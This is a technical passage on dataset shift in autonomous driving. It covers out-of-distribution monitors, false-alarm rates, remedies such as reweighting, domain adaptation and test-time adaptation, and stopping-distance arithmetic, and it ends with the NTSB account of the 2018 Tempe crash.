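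The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is too low. But the probabilities always add up to 1, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. Suppose a model gives a cow raw scores of 7 for vehicle, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist. Softmax converts these scores into a 99% probability that the cow is a vehicle. Scores of 1, −4 and −5 would give the same 99%, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. The 99% means that the cow resembles a vehicle much more than a pedestrian or a cyclist, which is weak evidence that it is a vehicle.

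Some monitors use the raw scores instead, but an unfamiliar object can have high raw scores too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on photographs with 14 models. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the monitors also accepted an average of more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

Low confidence can also be misleading. The models often had low confidence on familiar photographs that contained several objects, and the monitors separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Similarly, a detector should have low confidence about a distant pedestrian with three laser points on her, even though such pedestrians are common on the road.

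Engineers can train a model to give uncertain predictions on a collection of unusual images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of unusual images on most test sets, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared in altered images. That makes the method a poor choice for driving at night, when a car needs to recognise a pedestrian in a dark image as well as detect that the image is dark.

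Another method compares several models trained from different random starting points. Their combined uncertainty has two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement between the models

If two models both give a lane a 50% chance of being open, their predictions match and indicate that the scene is ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, their average is also 50%, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer.

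The models can also all make the same mistake, such as treating the closed lane as open, because they learned from the same recordings. Li and colleagues argue that more training data make this worse, since the models' outputs then become more similar even for unfamiliar inputs. Running five models takes roughly five times the computation of running one. Hodge and colleagues consider such approximations insufficient for most safety-critical monitoring during operation, though they can be useful in testing.

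### Distance and reconstruction

Before a network chooses a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers can record the average features of each class in the training data, then measure how far a new input lies from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance d also accounts for how much the features normally vary:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the new input's list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes the normal variation. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If vehicles average 10 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 has a distance of 3.

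This distance can fail because the network learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Keeping only the most useful features raised the scores of larger networks by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images. The best features for one set of unfamiliar images also worked badly for others. A car company that tuned its monitor on fog could easily make it worse at detecting unfamiliar streets.

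Another approach uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild similar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. However, the difference also depends on how complicated the image is. The alarm may miss dense fog, which can leave a nearly uniform grey image that is easy to rebuild, and may go off on an ordinary tree-lined street because fine detail is harder to rebuild.

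### Comparing sensors and measuring the weather

Comparing different sensors can reveal when one has failed. If radar detects something 40 metres ahead in fog and the camera image shows nothing there, the car has good reason to slow down, even though it can't tell which sensor is right. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) tests whether models can estimate how much each sensor can observe in bad weather and detect when sensors conflict. Comparing sensors works only if they fail differently. In the closed lane, cameras, LiDAR and radar all correctly detect an empty road, so comparing them reveals no problem.

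A monitor can also check whether detections make sense over time. If a detected pedestrian vanishes in the middle of an open crossing, or turns into a bicycle and back, the detector has probably made an error. In one test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), detection of a partly hidden stop sign was so late and uncertain that a car at 30 mph might not have stopped in time. Smoothing detections over more frames would remove some of the flicker but delay detection further.

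Direct checks avoid having to define "unusual". A rain sensor measures water on the windscreen, a light meter measures darkness, and the map shows whether the car is in its service area. The same study found that, of the weather settings it varied, fog density and the height of the sun affected detection most.

To measure fog, a car could compare LiDAR returns from a mapped wall with their strength on a clear day. The fog formula given earlier then yields the visibility:

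V = 6R / ln(1/s)

R is the distance to the wall and s is the share of the usual signal strength that remains. If a wall 50 metres away returns 22% of its usual strength, visibility is about 200 metres. A wet wall may also reflect less light, so the car should average over several landmarks.

Engineers can measure how reliable such checks are because they know which conditions they are testing. For a learned out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, they can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary driving, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) argues that they can't establish an absolute detection rate, because no dataset represents every unknown condition. The paper compares this with a location check for a system meant only for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and the check catches 99% of that half, it catches 49.5%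 of all out-of-scope use. That guarantee is useful, but engineers need other checks for out-of-scope use within Germany.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) emphasises that rain and snow reduce the car's physical abilities as well as the information from its sensors, so weather checks should also cover the road surface.

### Predicting the past to detect a shift

Prediction models offer another way to test whether conditions are familiar, because the car can soon compare their predictions with where other road users actually went. Waiting five seconds for that comparison would delay the warning. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids the wait by hiding part of the movement that the car has already recorded.

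They keep the part of an existing prediction model that summarises the scene, and train a new output stage for it. Given the first half of a vehicle's recorded path, the new stage predicts the second half. The car already has the true second half, so it can calculate the prediction error, or loss L, immediately. The monitor's score is the length of the loss's gradient:

S = ‖∇ₕL‖

Here h is the input to the last layer of the new stage. The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change if h changed slightly. A large value means the network's internal summary fits the observed movement badly. The monitor doesn't change the original prediction model, so it can't make that model's predictions worse.

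De Vita and colleagues tested the method on the Shifts dataset, whose unfamiliar scenes come from Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, or include rain, sleet or snow. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

| Method | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 71.0% |
| Best rival, which models the usual spread of the features | 56.8% |
| Four baseline versions from the Shifts benchmark | 50.9–52.8% |
| The new stage's loss, without the gradient | 51.0% |

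A simplified example with invented numbers suggests why the gradient works when the loss is useless. Suppose a model predicts a position with a standard deviation of 1 metre in one scene and 0.3 metres in another, and its error in each scene equals the standard deviation. Leaving out a constant, the loss is 0.5 in the first scene and −0.7 in the second. The gradient with respect to the predicted position is the error divided by the variance, which is 1 in the first scene and 3.3 in the second. The gradient therefore gives more weight to small errors in confident predictions, even though the loss is lower for them.

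An AUROC of 71% is a clear improvement, but the monitor still ranks 29% of pairs in the wrong order. The test also mixes new cities with precipitation, so you couldn't tell from an alarm whether the city or the weather had changed.

The results on Argoverse, another set of recorded traffic, are less convincing. The team removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect them. The AUROC ranged from 70.3% to 79.2%, higher than for every competing method. But unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the Shifts result, and results varied more between runs. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Designers of a monitor for a car would have to know in advance whether a high or a low score signals unfamiliar movement.

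They also tested whether the score could predict collisions one second ahead in a simple driving simulator. At intersections, its AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best competing method. Half of the test drives ended in a collision, so the task was very different from detecting rare failures in ordinary traffic. Calculating the score took only 3 to 4 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle to using it.

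### Drift between weeks of road testing

A company can look for shifts across weeks of driving rather than at single moments. This matters when it compares software versions, since a new version may score better only because it drove in easier traffic.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, developed with the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. The main dataset contains about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of other vehicles cutting in. One model summarises each recording in 64 numbers, and a second is trained to predict which of two periods or regions the recording came from. If the two sets of recordings have the same mix of scenes, the second model's accuracy on recordings it hasn't trained on can be no better than 50%.

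Each comparison used the same software version throughout. The second model was right 53.3% of the time when the two sets came from different weeks in one region, and 66.5% when they came from different regions in the same week. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and doubling the model's advantage over guessing gives a minimum for how much the sets differ. The share of scenes belonging to some group must differ by at least 6.7 percentage points between the weeks and 33 between the regions. The weekly drift was small but real, and changing region had a much larger effect.

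The next step is to find which kinds of scene are more common in one week than in the other. Lu and colleagues found more U-turns after a change of test route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road that repeatedly made the car slow down. They then reweighted the first week's scenes to match the second week's.

For example, suppose U-turns make up 10% of scenes in the first week and 20% in the second. If 30% of U-turns and 5% of other scenes are uncomfortable, the overall rate rises from 7.5% to 10% without any change in the software. Counting each U-turn from the first week twice, and each other scene slightly less than once, raises the first week's rate to 10% too, so a manager can see that the software didn't get worse.

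On the real data, the corrected estimates for two later periods were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the measured values. These values measured uncomfortable driving, so the result doesn't show that the method can correct crash rates, which depend on far fewer events. When the summary had 128 numbers instead of 64, the method found no specific differences to correct.

The method's inputs are movements and road features, not images, so it can detect darkness or rain only if they change how vehicles move. It also can't reweight scenes that are missing from the first week. When two datasets differ as much as the two regions did, it reports an overall shift without making a local correction. A company can use it to help compare two weeks in one city, but not to predict performance in a new city.

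### Why most alarms can be false

When real shifts are rare, most alarms from even a very good monitor are false, as with warnings about outdated maps. As an invented example, suppose 1% of driving minutes are shifted, and a monitor detects 95% of them but also raises false alarms in 5% of ordinary minutes. In 10,000 minutes, it would detect 95 of the 100 shifted minutes and raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, would be correct, and each car would have about three false alarms per hour of driving.

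The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common shifts are. If the scores of shifted and ordinary minutes follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 99%. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 71% and the same false-alarm rate would catch about 19% of the shifted minutes, and about 4% of its alarms would be correct. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that precision-recall curves are more informative when unusual inputs are rare, since precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

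Waiting for a second alarm helps if false alarms are independent. Two in a row would then occur in 0.25% of ordinary cases and 90% of shifted ones, and 78% of double alarms would be correct. In practice, the same tunnel or odd billboard may trigger both alarms. Outside information, such as a weather forecast, is more reliable. If 30% of minutes are expected to be shifted because a storm is forecast, 89% of the original monitor's single alarms should be correct.

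### What the car can do with an alarm

An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still justify a mild response. Suppose slowing down causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 if the shift is real, while stopping causes 15 and prevents 50. At 16%, slowing down prevents an average of 3.2 units, more than it causes, but stopping prevents only 8, less than it causes. If a second check raises the probability to 60%, stopping becomes the better choice, with a net benefit of 15 units compared with 11 for slowing down. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a car needs several levels of response instead of one emergency stop.

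Slowing down gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. Its main drawback is the difference in speed from the traffic behind. On a freeway, a car going 65 mph that starts 100 metres behind one going 35 mph catches up in about 7.5 seconds.

Remote staff can recognise a closed lane or a harmless carnival float, but false alarms take up their time. If each car raises three false alarms an hour and each alarm takes two minutes, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs about 100 people on duty just to dismiss them. A storm can also trigger alarms across the whole fleet at once, when it may also be disrupting the network connection.

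Pulling over removes the car from traffic, but only if it can find and reach a safe place using the same sensors that triggered the alarm. If it can't, it may have to stop in its lane, where it risks a rear-end collision, blocks emergency vehicles and may leave its passengers in danger. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how a car stops both affect safety. A car that starts pulling over early, while its sensors still work well, has more places to choose from.

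A car that detects a change in conditions must still respond to it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, treats some exits from the ODD as inevitable in open traffic. The truck has to measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside its limits and then carry out a manoeuvre in response. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work only about 86% of the time.

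Another problem is that a system can switch rapidly in and out of its ODD when a measurement hovers around a fixed limit, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes. A car that stopped whenever visibility fell below 100 metres and set off again at 101 would keep stopping and starting in patchy fog. Requiring 150 metres before it resumes would prevent most of this, but the car would wait longer.

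Suspending service before bad weather arrives keeps cars from having to drive in it or make a difficult stop. Waymo's weather limits after the San Antonio flood had the same aim. The operator loses income, and its riders need other transport, which may be no safer in a storm. A suspension also has to start early enough for the cars to finish their trips and park.

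## What reduces the loss?

Engineers can respond to a shift by changing the training data, the model, the sensors or the service. These remedies differ most in what data they need from the new condition.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new condition | How soon it can help |
|---|---|---|
| More recordings | Drives in that condition, usually labelled | After collection and retraining |
| Reweighting | Some labelled examples in the training set | After retraining |
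| Domain adaptation | Recordings with few or no labels | After retraining |
| Test-time adaptation | Nothing in advance | Within seconds, on the road |
| Generated scenes | A generator that can imitate the condition | After retraining |
| Another kind of sensor | Hardware that still works there | After refitting the cars and retraining |
| Restricting the service | A way to recognise the condition | The same day |

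### More hours of the same mix

Sun and colleagues trained their PointPillars detector on random subsets of Waymo's training scenes, with each subset containing the smaller ones. The table shows the detector's 2019 AP scores at LEVEL_2.

| Share of the training data | Scenes | Vehicle AP | Pedestrian AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 80 | 29.7 | 39.5 |
| 30% | about 240 | 41.4 | 45.7 |
| 50% | about 400 | 46.3 | 50.3 |
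| 100% | 798 | 49.8 | 53.0 |

Ten times as much data raised the vehicle score by 20 points, but the gains shrank quickly. Each doubling added about 7 points between 10% and 30% of the data, while the last doubling added only 3.5 points.

Because the slices were random, they all had roughly the same mix of conditions. The smallest had about 8 night scenes and the full set had 79, and rain was almost absent from both. The experiment therefore measures the effect of more data, but provides little evidence about the effect of covering more conditions. Another thousand dry scenes would improve the detector's boxes in dry weather, but would give it no examples of cars in heavy rain.

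A much larger experiment had the same design. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model that predicts the car's path for the next three seconds from one front camera. They used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and kept the mix the same at every size, with about 9% of the data from night and 5% from snowy or icy roads. The error followed the curve

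E(x) = E∞ + βx^c

where x is the number of hours, E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and β and c describe how fast the rest shrinks. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the fitted values were E∞ = 0.543, β = 1.358 and c = −0.396.

Naumann and colleagues estimated that lowering the final error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data. A 3% reduction would take 29,000 hours, and a 5% reduction 273,000. On the fitted curve, the error with 8,192 hours of data is about 0.58, and even unlimited data of the same mix would lower it by less than 7%. These estimates may be too optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that took 8,192.

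Part of that limit came from the model's size. A model with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result. Waymo's study of prediction and planning, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), found no such early limit. It used about 500,000 hours of driving and reports that performance improves as a power law of the computing power used for training.

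More hours of training data helped much less when the model had to steer. Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a simulator on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The distance driven before the car left the road levelled off at around 1 kilometre with 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to a dataset shift caused by the model's own driving. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so even many more hours of recordings add few examples of how to return to it. Once the model drifts, it is in an unfamiliar position. The team suggests generating examples of recovery and training on them. Two simulated highway scenarios are a narrow test, however, and the simulator's images differ from real ones.

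### Choosing which drives to add

If volume brings diminishing returns, it makes sense to choose recordings for what they add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, started with a driving model trained on 1,000 ten-second clips. They then chose more from a pool of 31,539 clips recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Small trial runs gave them a curve for each city:

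gain = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added from the city, a is the most that the city's clips can contribute, and τ sets how slowly the gain levels off. The method adds one clip at a time, always from the city whose next clip has the largest predicted gain. At first it chose only clips from Boston and Singapore. After about 500 clips, it chose mostly from Pittsburgh. It hardly used Las Vegas until the predicted gains from the other cities were small.

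The test score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, rule-following, progress and comfort, was 72.0 before the team added any clips. Adding 4,000 random clips raised it to 80.4, while adding only 1,000 chosen clips instead raised it to 81.7. The choice of city doesn't explain all of these results, because the team also ranked the clips within each city. In a second experiment, the ranking accounted for most of the gain up to about 800 clips.

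Choosing the clips on which the model was least certain worked badly. With 4,000 such clips, the score was 73.5, far below the result for random clips. A company that collected only such clips from its cars could end up with many unusual scenes that do little to improve the model.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found rare scenarios more useful than random ones. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also distinguishes coverage from the number of frames. However, collecting the missing scenarios requires knowing which ones they are.

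Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Coverage*, use unlabelled recordings from the place where the car will drive. A language model describes each recording in short statements, such as "The road is wet", and the method counts how often each statement occurs. It then selects training clips to minimise

D = Σ p × log(p / s)

where p is a statement's share in the new place and s is its share in the selected clips. D becomes very large if something common in the new place is nearly missing from the training set.

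On difficult scenes from Pittsburgh, a model trained on clips selected this way scored 20.2, while models trained on clips from two methods that chose for variety without using Pittsburgh data scored 15.7 and 15.8. After the team added Las Vegas as a second target, the new method's score there was 38.1, compared with 29.7 and 31.2 for the other two. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it had access to the unlabelled test scenes themselves, whereas a company would have only a sample of the streets its cars will later drive on. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't cover very rare cases that are missing from both the sample and the language model's general knowledge.

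### Reweighting what is already there

Engineers can also correct the mix without adding recordings. Suppose condition c makes up a share p(c) of the training data and q(c) of the driving, and the model's average error in it is L(c). The error in use is the sum of q(c)L(c) over all conditions. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(c) gives

Σ q(c)L(c) = Σ p(c) × [q(c) / p(c)] × L(c)

The right-hand side is an average over the training data, with each example weighted by q(c)/p(c). Minimising it should therefore have the same effect, on average, as training on data with the right mix, provided the night scenes in the training set resemble those the car will meet.

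As an illustration, suppose a company trains on Waymo's 798 scenes, of which 79 are at night, for a service that does 40% of its driving at night. Each night scene gets a weight of 0.4 / (79/798) ≈ 4.04, and every other scene gets 0.6 / (719/798) ≈ 0.666. The weights still add up to 798, but the result now depends more heavily on a few scenes. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

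(Σw)² / Σw² = 798² / (79 × 4.04² + 719 × 0.666²) ≈ 396

If all scenes vary equally, a weighted average over the 798 scenes is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 396. That extra noise may be acceptable in exchange for the right mix of conditions. A rarer condition would reduce this effective sample size much more. If just one scene showed snow and the car would spend 10% of its time in snow, that scene would have a weight of about 80 and the effective sample size would fall to 91. The model might then learn the particular parked cars in that scene instead of what snow generally looks like.

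If no training scene shows snow, there are no snow examples to reweight. Reweighting may also change little when a model is large enough to fit every training scene, because higher accuracy in one scene then doesn't require lower accuracy in another.

Matching the training data to the mix of scenes in the new place doesn't always give the best results. When Chang and colleagues repeated rare content more often than an exact match required, the score on difficult scenes rose from 24.4 to 26.2. More examples of common scenes soon add little, so extra weight on rare ones can help more than an accurate mix. The test contained mainly difficult scenes, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary traffic.

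### Learning from unlabelled recordings

A car can record thousands of hours of driving in a new condition long before anyone labels them. Domain adaptation uses these unlabeled recordings in two main ways.

Feature alignment tries to make the network's internal description of a scene independent of the domain. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from these features whether a scene came from, say, day or night. Engineers train the main network to detect objects in the labelled day scenes and to make the discriminator fail:

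minimise (detection error by day) − λ × (discriminator's error)

The setting λ controls how much the second aim counts. If training succeeds, a pedestrian at night produces much the same features as one at noon, so the part of the network trained on daytime labels can recognise her.

Aligning features can be harmful under label shift, when the mix of objects changes. Suppose pedestrians make up 10% of the objects in the labelled suburban data and 40% downtown. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both places, the detector must label the same share of objects as pedestrians in both. A detector that is perfect in the suburb would then label only 10% of the downtown objects as pedestrians and miss at least three-quarters of the pedestrians there. Alignment is therefore safer for a change in light than for a move from the suburbs to a crowded centre.

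In self-training, the detector labels the new recordings and then learns from its own labels. *ST3D* (2021) describes a version for LiDAR. To move from Waymo's data to KITTI's, the detector trains on Waymo's labelled scenes and then draws boxes in KITTI's unlabelled ones. The method keeps boxes that score above 0.6 as labels, discards those below 0.25 and excludes the uncertain ones in between from the training signal. The detector trains on these labels for 30 passes through the data and redraws them every second pass.

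A detector trained on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the new recordings contain 100 cars, and the detector marks 70 with high confidence and 10 with low confidence, and misses the other 20. Training then treats those 20 cars as background, which makes the detector more likely to miss similar cars in the next round. A stricter confidence threshold removes some false boxes but also leaves more real cars unlabelled.

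Systematic errors are harder to filter out because the detector makes them with high confidence. A detector trained on Waymo's large cars draws boxes that are too big for the German cars in KITTI, and the labels it generates repeat the error. *ST3D* therefore resizes the cars in Waymo's scenes at random, to between 0.75 and 1.1 times their size, before self-training begins. An average Waymo car of 4.80 metres becomes between 3.60 and 5.28 metres long, a range that includes KITTI's average of 3.89. The labels also follow Waymo's conventions about how tightly to draw a box and which objects to mark, so they can differ from KITTI's even when the detector finds the right object.

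*ST3D++* (2021) treats these faulty labels as the central problem. It adds correctly labelled scenes from the original domain to the self-training to counteract wrong updates. It reports better results than *ST3D* for cars, pedestrians and cyclists in every transfer it tested. However, these transfers are between datasets that differ in sensors and labelling as well as location.

Neither approach helps with a concept shift. If a model classifies a coned-off lane as open with high confidence, self-training adds thousands of examples with the same wrong label. A few human labels often help more. In the transfer from Germany to the United States, training on ten labelled scenes helped more than correcting car sizes without labelled scenes.

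### Adapting on the road

Test-time adaptation changes the model while the car is driving, so it could respond to a condition that nobody recorded. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* presents a method that adjusts a few scale and shift settings inside the network, on average 0.11% of its parameters. At each frame it tries to reduce

(uncertainty of the detections) + λ × (predicted position − actual position)²

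For a detection with confidence q, the uncertainty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The other term compares the car's position predicted from the previous frame with its current position.

The method includes the position term because a model can also become confident in a wrong prediction. To keep small errors from accumulating, the method holds every setting within 0.005 of a running average and undoes any change that doesn't reduce the position error.

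The team tested six driving models on nuScenes images with severe artificial disturbances. The table shows how much of the lost performance the method recovered on average.

| Disturbance | Path error recovered | Collision rate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Changed brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Position errors and motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

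One model, which recovered 95% of a loss of only 2 centimetres, raised the six models' average recovery from 24.7% to 36.4%. UniAD is more typical. Noise raised its collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%, still about two and a half times the original rate. In a separate test that allowed only one adjustment before each plan, seven models recovered an average of 9.3% of their lost driving score.

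Artificial disturbances are weak evidence about real weather, but adaptation also helped with a real change of location. In three districts of Singapore, it removed 10% to 36% of the extra path error of a model trained in Boston, and 8% to 45% of its extra collisions. Adaptation did not noticeably worsen results on undisturbed images.

These tests may overstate what the method would do in a driverless car. A human drove in the nuScenes recordings, so the "actual position" shows the model what a competent driver did. A driverless car follows its own plan, so if it plans a path into a closed lane and drives there, the predicted and actual positions agree and the position term doesn't reveal the mistake. The paper also describes a simulated drive in which UniAD controlled the car. With disturbed images, the car sideswiped another that cut in, and with adaptation it finished the route without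 a collision, but one case can't show how often the method would help.

The position term also depends on an accurate position. When the team added random errors of around 4 metres and 10 degrees, the term no longer improved UniAD's path error. The benefit takes time to appear, as UniAD recovered none of the loss in the first five frames of a scene (about two and a half seconds) and around a quarter of it towards the end.

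Chang and colleagues object that adapting on the road slows the model down and makes it harder to validate. Speed may be the smaller problem, since this method took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame, although on data-centre hardware. Validation is the harder problem because after ten minutes of fog, the model is no longer exactly the one engineers tested, and each car in the fleet may have changed differently.

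### Generating the missing scenes

Engineers can try to generate conditions that are missing from the recordings. An image model can turn a noon scene into night or a dry street into a snowy one without moving the cars, so the existing bounding boxes remain valid. Generative video models and simulators can also create new traffic.

*FPD-Drive* (2026) adds 158,800 generated scenes to about 240,000 existing ones for one version of its driving model. Nearly all the new scenes contain turns, which were scarce in the original data. The engineers specify the road, the camera positions and a box for each object before a video model generates the images, so they already have the correct labels.

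*OpenLongTail* (2026) instead converts existing videos into scenes with several camera views. Its footage includes workers and police officers directing traffic by hand. In closed-loop tests, adding these scenes improved driving around unusual vehicles, cyclists and complex intersections. The paper illustrates this with representative cases, which are less convincing than a failure rate over many drives. The benefit depended on how well the source videos matched the test conditions.

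Evidence from real roads is mixed. Xie and colleagues' altered images recovered only a small part of the loss in real night and rain, whereas Lambert and Hays's simulated map changes prepared models for real ones. Deleting a crossing from a map creates exactly the mismatch that the model has to find, while darkening a noon image leaves out much of what makes night difficult. Semantic Point Generation, which adds laser points instead of whole scenes, also left most of the loss from rain unrecovered.

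A video model that generates driving scenes also learns from recordings, so it may be least accurate in the conditions that are hardest to film. It could produce convincing snow on the road but get the effect of slush on a lens wrong. To check whether generated night scenes help, engineers could train one detector with them, another without them and a third with the same number of real night scenes instead, then test all three on real streets at night. Comparing the first and third detectors would show whether generated scenes help as much as recorded ones.

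### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps most when it can still measure what the first no longer can. LiDAR can do this for cameras in the dark, and radar can do it for LiDAR in fog.

Combining cameras and LiDAR helps less when the same objects are difficult for both sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in heavy rain the cameras miss 30% of pedestrians and the LiDAR misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same 6% of pedestrians. Now suppose that half of the pedestrians are far away, that the cameras miss 60% of these and the LiDAR misses 40%, and that neither misses anyone nearby. Each sensor's overall miss rate is unchanged, but both now miss the same 12% of all pedestrians, even if their misses among the distant ones are unrelated. Multiplying the two overall miss rates can therefore make a combined system look much safer than it is.

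Extra sensors don't help with an empty lane that an earlier sign has closed, because the car needs to remember the sign.

Adding more sensors of the same kind mostly widens the view, and extra cameras would still lose detail in the dark. When Naumann and colleagues added two side cameras to the front one, the overall path error hardly changed, because most of the driving was lane keeping. On turns and lane changes, the error fell by 4 to 5%.

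A combined model also has to learn which sensor to rely on in different conditions. If its training data contain only clear days, it may still depend on the cameras at night, as SemanticBEVFusion apparently did. Engineers can counter this by randomly blanking out or degrading one sensor during training, so that the model has to use the others.

### Restricting the service instead

None of these methods removes the loss completely in the tests described here, and a partial recovery can lower the miss rate less than restricting when the vehicles drive. The illustrative fleet that does 40% of its driving at night had an overall miss rate of 11%, which would fall to 5% if it stopped driving after dark. A method that recovered a quarter of the night-time loss would lower the overall rate only to 9.5%, and one that recovered half would lower it to 8%.

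A company that keeps its cars out of difficult conditions can't offer rides in them and, unless it keeps testing there, loses data too. A fleet that never drives in snow, for example, doesn't collect the recordings it would need to start. Waymo avoids this by sending cars into snow and onto freeways with specialists at the wheel, while keeping passenger trips out of both.

Restrictions also fail if they are too narrow, as Waymo's first attempt to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes did in November. Taking the cars off freeways altogether was cruder, but it didn't depend on recognising each closure. A clear boundary, such as a road type or an hour of the day, is therefore a better first response than a limit that relies on the perception that just failed. The company can then collect recordings in the excluded condition, retrain the system, and lift the restriction in stages. Waymo's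 cars entered closed lanes again after their first return to the freeways, so the test before reopening has to be demanding.

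## How do these shifts affect crashes and the case for safety?

Before a company lets its cars drive in a condition it had excluded, it needs to know how many crashes the remaining errors would cause. A detection score doesn't measure this. The danger to a pedestrian in the road depends mostly on how far away the car is when it detects her.

### From a late detection to an impact

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second. It takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

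d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. The car covers 8.3 metres during the delay and 23.1 metres while braking, about 31 metres in all. If it detects the pedestrian at 25 metres, it is 6.5 metres short and hits her at

√(2a × shortfall) = √(2 × 6 × 6.5) ≈ 8.8 m/s

or about 32 km/h. On a wet road, where the same car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 43 metres. The table applies these illustrative values to other distances.

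| Distance at detection | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 35 m | Stops in time | 29 km/h |
| 25 m | 32 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 15 m | 51 km/h | 54 km/h |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the shortfall, so even a small shortfall matters. On the dry road, a car that needs one more metre to stop hits the pedestrian at 12 km/h. Rain can increase the shortfall by delaying detection and lengthening the stopping distance.

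The formula also gives the effect of missed frames. A car that could first detect the pedestrian at 35 metres on the dry road has 3.5 metres to spare, which it covers in about two frames at ten frames per second. It can still stop in time if it misses her in the first frame, but if it misses her in the first five, it hits her at about 27 km/h.

Those five missed frames barely change AP. If the pedestrian stays in view for a whole 200-frame scene, they lower the recall for her by 2.5 percentage points, whether they come at the critical moment or long after it. AP also doesn't take the car's path into account, so missing someone on the far pavement lowers it as much as missing someone directly ahead. If a test set contains equal numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, missing a parked car can lower the overall score just as much as missing a pedestrian. A more useful test for braking would include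 only road users in or near the car's path, and check whether the car detects each of them while it still has room to stop.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with a driving system developed by Uber, and an operator sat behind the wheel. It was dark, and the woman was not at a crosswalk. The investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) points to causes other than poor night vision. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's own data.

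| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
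| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for the SUV to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point where it hit her, and it could have stopped in about 52 metres, even with a half-second delay and the system's limits on braking. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

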